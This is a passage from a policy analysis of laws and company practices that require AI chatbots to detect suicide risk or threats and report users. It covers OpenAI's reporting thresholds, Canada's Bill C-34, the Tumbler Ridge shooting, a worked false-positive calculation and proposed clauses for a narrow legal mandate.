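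A member of the House of Lords objected that this "very broad power is not matched by substance" (Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026)). Suicidal thoughts are not a crime, so a duty tied only to offences would not cover them, although New York and California address them. In December 2026 the government opened a seven-week consultation on making more chatbots protect users from illegal content (DCMS's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026)).

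The EU's duty to report threats to life predates this debate and applies only to hosting services, which store information for their users. It is unsettled whether a chatbot that saves conversations counts as a hosting service. If it does not, the duty does not apply, but the provider may also lose the protection of the Digital Services Act's ban on general monitoring. The EU's AI Act mainly requires chatbots to disclose that they are machines, and does not require providers to search for dangerous conversations.

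### What AI companies do by choice

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a much broader search than any of these laws requires. OpenAI uses classifiers, reasoning models, hash matching and blocklists to find possible violations of its rules. Those rules cover threats, harassment, terrorism, weapons development, illicit activity, damage to property or computer systems, and attempts to get around its safeguards. Trained staff read flagged conversations in context and can ban the user, who may appeal. If they find an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI notifies the police.

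OpenAI treats self-harm differently. ChatGPT suggests crisis services, and if a teenager's account is linked to a parent's, the parent may receive an alert about acute distress without seeing the conversation. In April 2026 the company also planned to let adults name a trusted contact to receive such alerts.

OpenAI has loosened its threshold for reporting users to the police. In 2025 its published test was an "imminent threat of serious physical harm to others" (quoted by Al-Sibai in Futurism). By February 2026 the company had made its criteria "more flexible", because a user may never mention a target, a method or a time. Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the change in a letter to Canada's AI minister after a mass shooting, and promised to strengthen the criteria further with the government's help. OpenAI was still looking for the same kinds of content,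 but more of what it flagged could now be reported to the police. The company considered the change and consulted experts, but no legislature voted on it and nobody outside the company could have refused it.

Governments can also ask for the data. Under its user data policy, OpenAI discloses user data in response to valid legal process, or in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury (OpenAI, 2026). If the company still has a record it made to help a distressed user, an investigator could therefore obtain it for another purpose.

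### How chatbots differ from messaging services

A chatbot company already has access to its users' messages because it has to process each one to answer it. Critics of message scanning assume that getting this access is the hard part, but a chatbot company can scan messages without installing a scanner on anyone's phone or weakening end-to-end encryption. This makes it considerably easier to extend scanning to new purposes, and it means the encryption argument that succeeded in *Podchasov* doesn't apply.

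Adding a new type of content to scan for takes little work, because the same language model can check content against a written policy on any subject. A company may already be running the necessary detector to enforce its own rules before any law addresses the harm.

The length and intimacy of chatbot conversations have mixed effects. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) reports that children and adults both turn to chatbots for companionship, and The Logic notes that regulating chatbots involves much more private content than regulating social media. An investigator would learn more about someone from a year of such conversations than from a folder of photographs, so authorities have more reason to ask to use the scanning for other purposes. But long conversations take longer to review, and their context can also help reviewers correct mistakes, for instance by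 showing that an apparent threat is dialogue for a novel.

A chatbot's ability to respond to the user is the best protection against a widening of consequences. It can show the number of a crisis service without alerting the company's staff or the police. The user can see that the system has reacted, which makes a wrongful target easier to notice, as with upload prevention. But a mild response also makes new targets easier to accept, because few legislators would oppose a helpful message about gambling or extremism.

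### A suicide-risk duty in five directions

A law that required chatbot companies to detect suicide risk and refer users to a crisis service could plausibly be extended in each of the five directions. Existing laws or company policies already contain most of these extensions.

- Target: the duty expands to people who might hurt others. C-34 puts both in one sentence, whereas New York dropped the second.
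- Method: the detector moves from explicit statements to patterns. OpenAI already looks for signs that emerge only over a long conversation or across several. A law that asks for "reasonable efforts" would not clearly prevent a company from doing this.
- Place: the duty moves from companion chatbots to general assistants, and from large services to small ones. Under C-34, the government could designate a smaller chatbot service by regulation if it posed a significant risk of harm.
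- Consequence: a referral becomes an alert to a parent, and then a call to the police.
- Legal force or duration: a recommendation to notify the police becomes an order. The duty to detect would have no duration left to extend if, like New York's and California's, it was permanent from the start.

The first of these steps greatly changes the share of flags that are wrong. A hypothetical service handles 100 million conversations a day. One in 1,000 contains a real sign of suicide risk, and one in a million contains a real plan to attack someone. For each target, the detector catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other conversations. All these inputs are invented, and real rates could be much higher or lower. The precision formula gives these daily results.

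| Target | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide risk | 90,000 | about 100,000 | 47% |
| Planned violence against others | 90 | about 100,000 | 0.09% |

For suicide risk, a precision of 47% may be acceptable if a wrong flag only adds a crisis number to the chatbot's answer. It is harder to accept under C-34, because the service would have to needlessly interrupt about 100,000 conversations a day. A novelist or a grieving widow might only be irritated, but some people would learn not to mention their feelings at all.

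The second target doubles the number of wrong flags but adds only 90 correct ones. If each flagged conversation takes five minutes to read, reviewing the new flags would require about 1,000 people working eight-hour days. Without review, the police would receive more than 1,000 false reports for every correct one.

### The case for wider monitoring

In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to police cited in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI's software had flagged the killer's ChatGPT account the previous June. Staff reviewed it and banned the user, but did not tell the police because they saw no credible and imminent planning. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would have reported the account under the newer criteria. OpenAI discovered a second account only after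 the killer's name became public.

It is hard to tell bereaved families that a company was right not to pass on such a warning. paNOW reports that Sean Fraser, the federal justice minister, said the government needed to understand which conversations the police are "currently blind to". British Columbia's attorney general welcomed C-34 but thought it fell short of what the province wanted (The Canadian Press, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*, 2026).

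Lawsuits also give AI companies a reason to monitor their users more, even without a new law and before a court has ruled on the allegations. Kristie Carrier is suing OpenAI after her daughter's suicide, according to rdnewsNOW's *AI safety advocates say bill a good first step on regulation* (2026). NetNewsLedger's *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?* (2026) mentions a California suit alleging that OpenAI should have alerted the police to warning signs in a user's conversations.

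The Tumbler Ridge case is a better argument for a lower reporting threshold than for a broader search, because the existing search had already found the killer's first account. Local police also had information that OpenAI lacked. *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, from the Canadian policy institute CIGI, points out that the police knew about the killer's mental-health crises and firearms in the home. Combining this information with the conversations might have revealed the danger, which is the strongest reason for companies to report sooner. But CIGI uses the same facts to argue that companies lack the context to judge threats, which even health professionals find difficult, and that a legal duty would encourage companies to report too much.

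Both arguments are sound, and which one outweighs the other depends on how many reports the police can assess. JCCF (2026), a Canadian civil liberties group, has a more fundamental objection, which is that such proposals risk putting private conversations with AI under state surveillance. In paNOW's report, the law professor Emily Laidlaw says that the police should learn of serious threats, but that any law should be narrow enough to protect users' privacy.

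### Clauses for a narrow mandate

A legislature that wants to help suicidal users without creating a general monitoring system could adopt four clauses that apply the drafting tools already described to chatbots.

> **Scope.** A provider must make reasonable efforts to recognise when a user expresses an intention to die or harm themselves, and must then show the user how to reach a crisis service staffed by people. Nobody may use a flag made under this duty for any other purpose. Only a new act may extend the duty to another harm or kind of service, or add a consequence.

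The main drawback is that this law doesn't require companies to do anything when a user describes a plan to attack a school. The legislature would have to deal with threats to others separately, and someone could be hurt while it deliberates. Companies would also have to keep the flags required by this law separate from those they make under their own rules, which duplicates work when one conversation concerns both.

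> **Reporting.** No flag goes to the police automatically. If a trained person has read the conversation and believes the user's life is in immediate danger, the provider may give emergency services the facts they need to help. It must tell the user afterwards unless this would put somebody at risk. It must delete flags within 30 days unless the user asks it to keep them. Each year it must publish the number of users it referred, emergency calls it made, and flags its reviewers judged wrong.

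Some people will die whom an earlier call would have saved, and a stranger will still read some very private conversations. Deletion stops the police from reusing old flags, but it can destroy evidence a bereaved family needs to prove that a company ignored a warning. A court order to preserve particular records would reduce that problem, but only for families who act within 30 days.

> **Audit.** An independent auditor must test the detector before launch, once a year, and after every major change to the model or its instructions. The tests must include harmless conversations about grief, fiction, medicine, politics and crime. The provider must publish the detector's instructions and error rates. If the detector flags unrelated subjects, the provider may respond to flags only by showing crisis information until it fixes the fault.

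Audits cost money, which is hardest on small companies, and they could delay improvements. *SITO* uses a statistical method that would require a detector to classify about 3,800 harmless conversations without a mistake to show that its false positive rate is below 0.1%. Published instructions would also help users who want to avoid the crisis message. In return, outsiders could check whether the detector still had only one purpose, which California's count of referrals does not show.

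> **Expiry.** The provider's permission to have people review flags and contact emergency services ends after four years unless the legislature renews it. Legislators must receive an independent evaluation at least six months before they vote on renewal. The duty to show crisis information does not expire.

If legislators miss the deadline, emergency calls under this law stop even if they were saving lives, though keeping the crisis message limits the damage. C-34 instead requires a ministerial review within three years and every five years after that, according to DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026). That is safer for users in danger, but the monitoring continues if nobody acts on a review.

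These clauses would not limit what a company searches for under its own rules. C-34 has a useful provision for this, which would make companies disclose their criteria for notifying the police of threats to life and how many times they did so. A broader version could require them to publish every subject they search for and everyone who may receive the results. This would somewhat help people trying to avoid detection, and companies could still change their rules at will, but they would have to do so in public.
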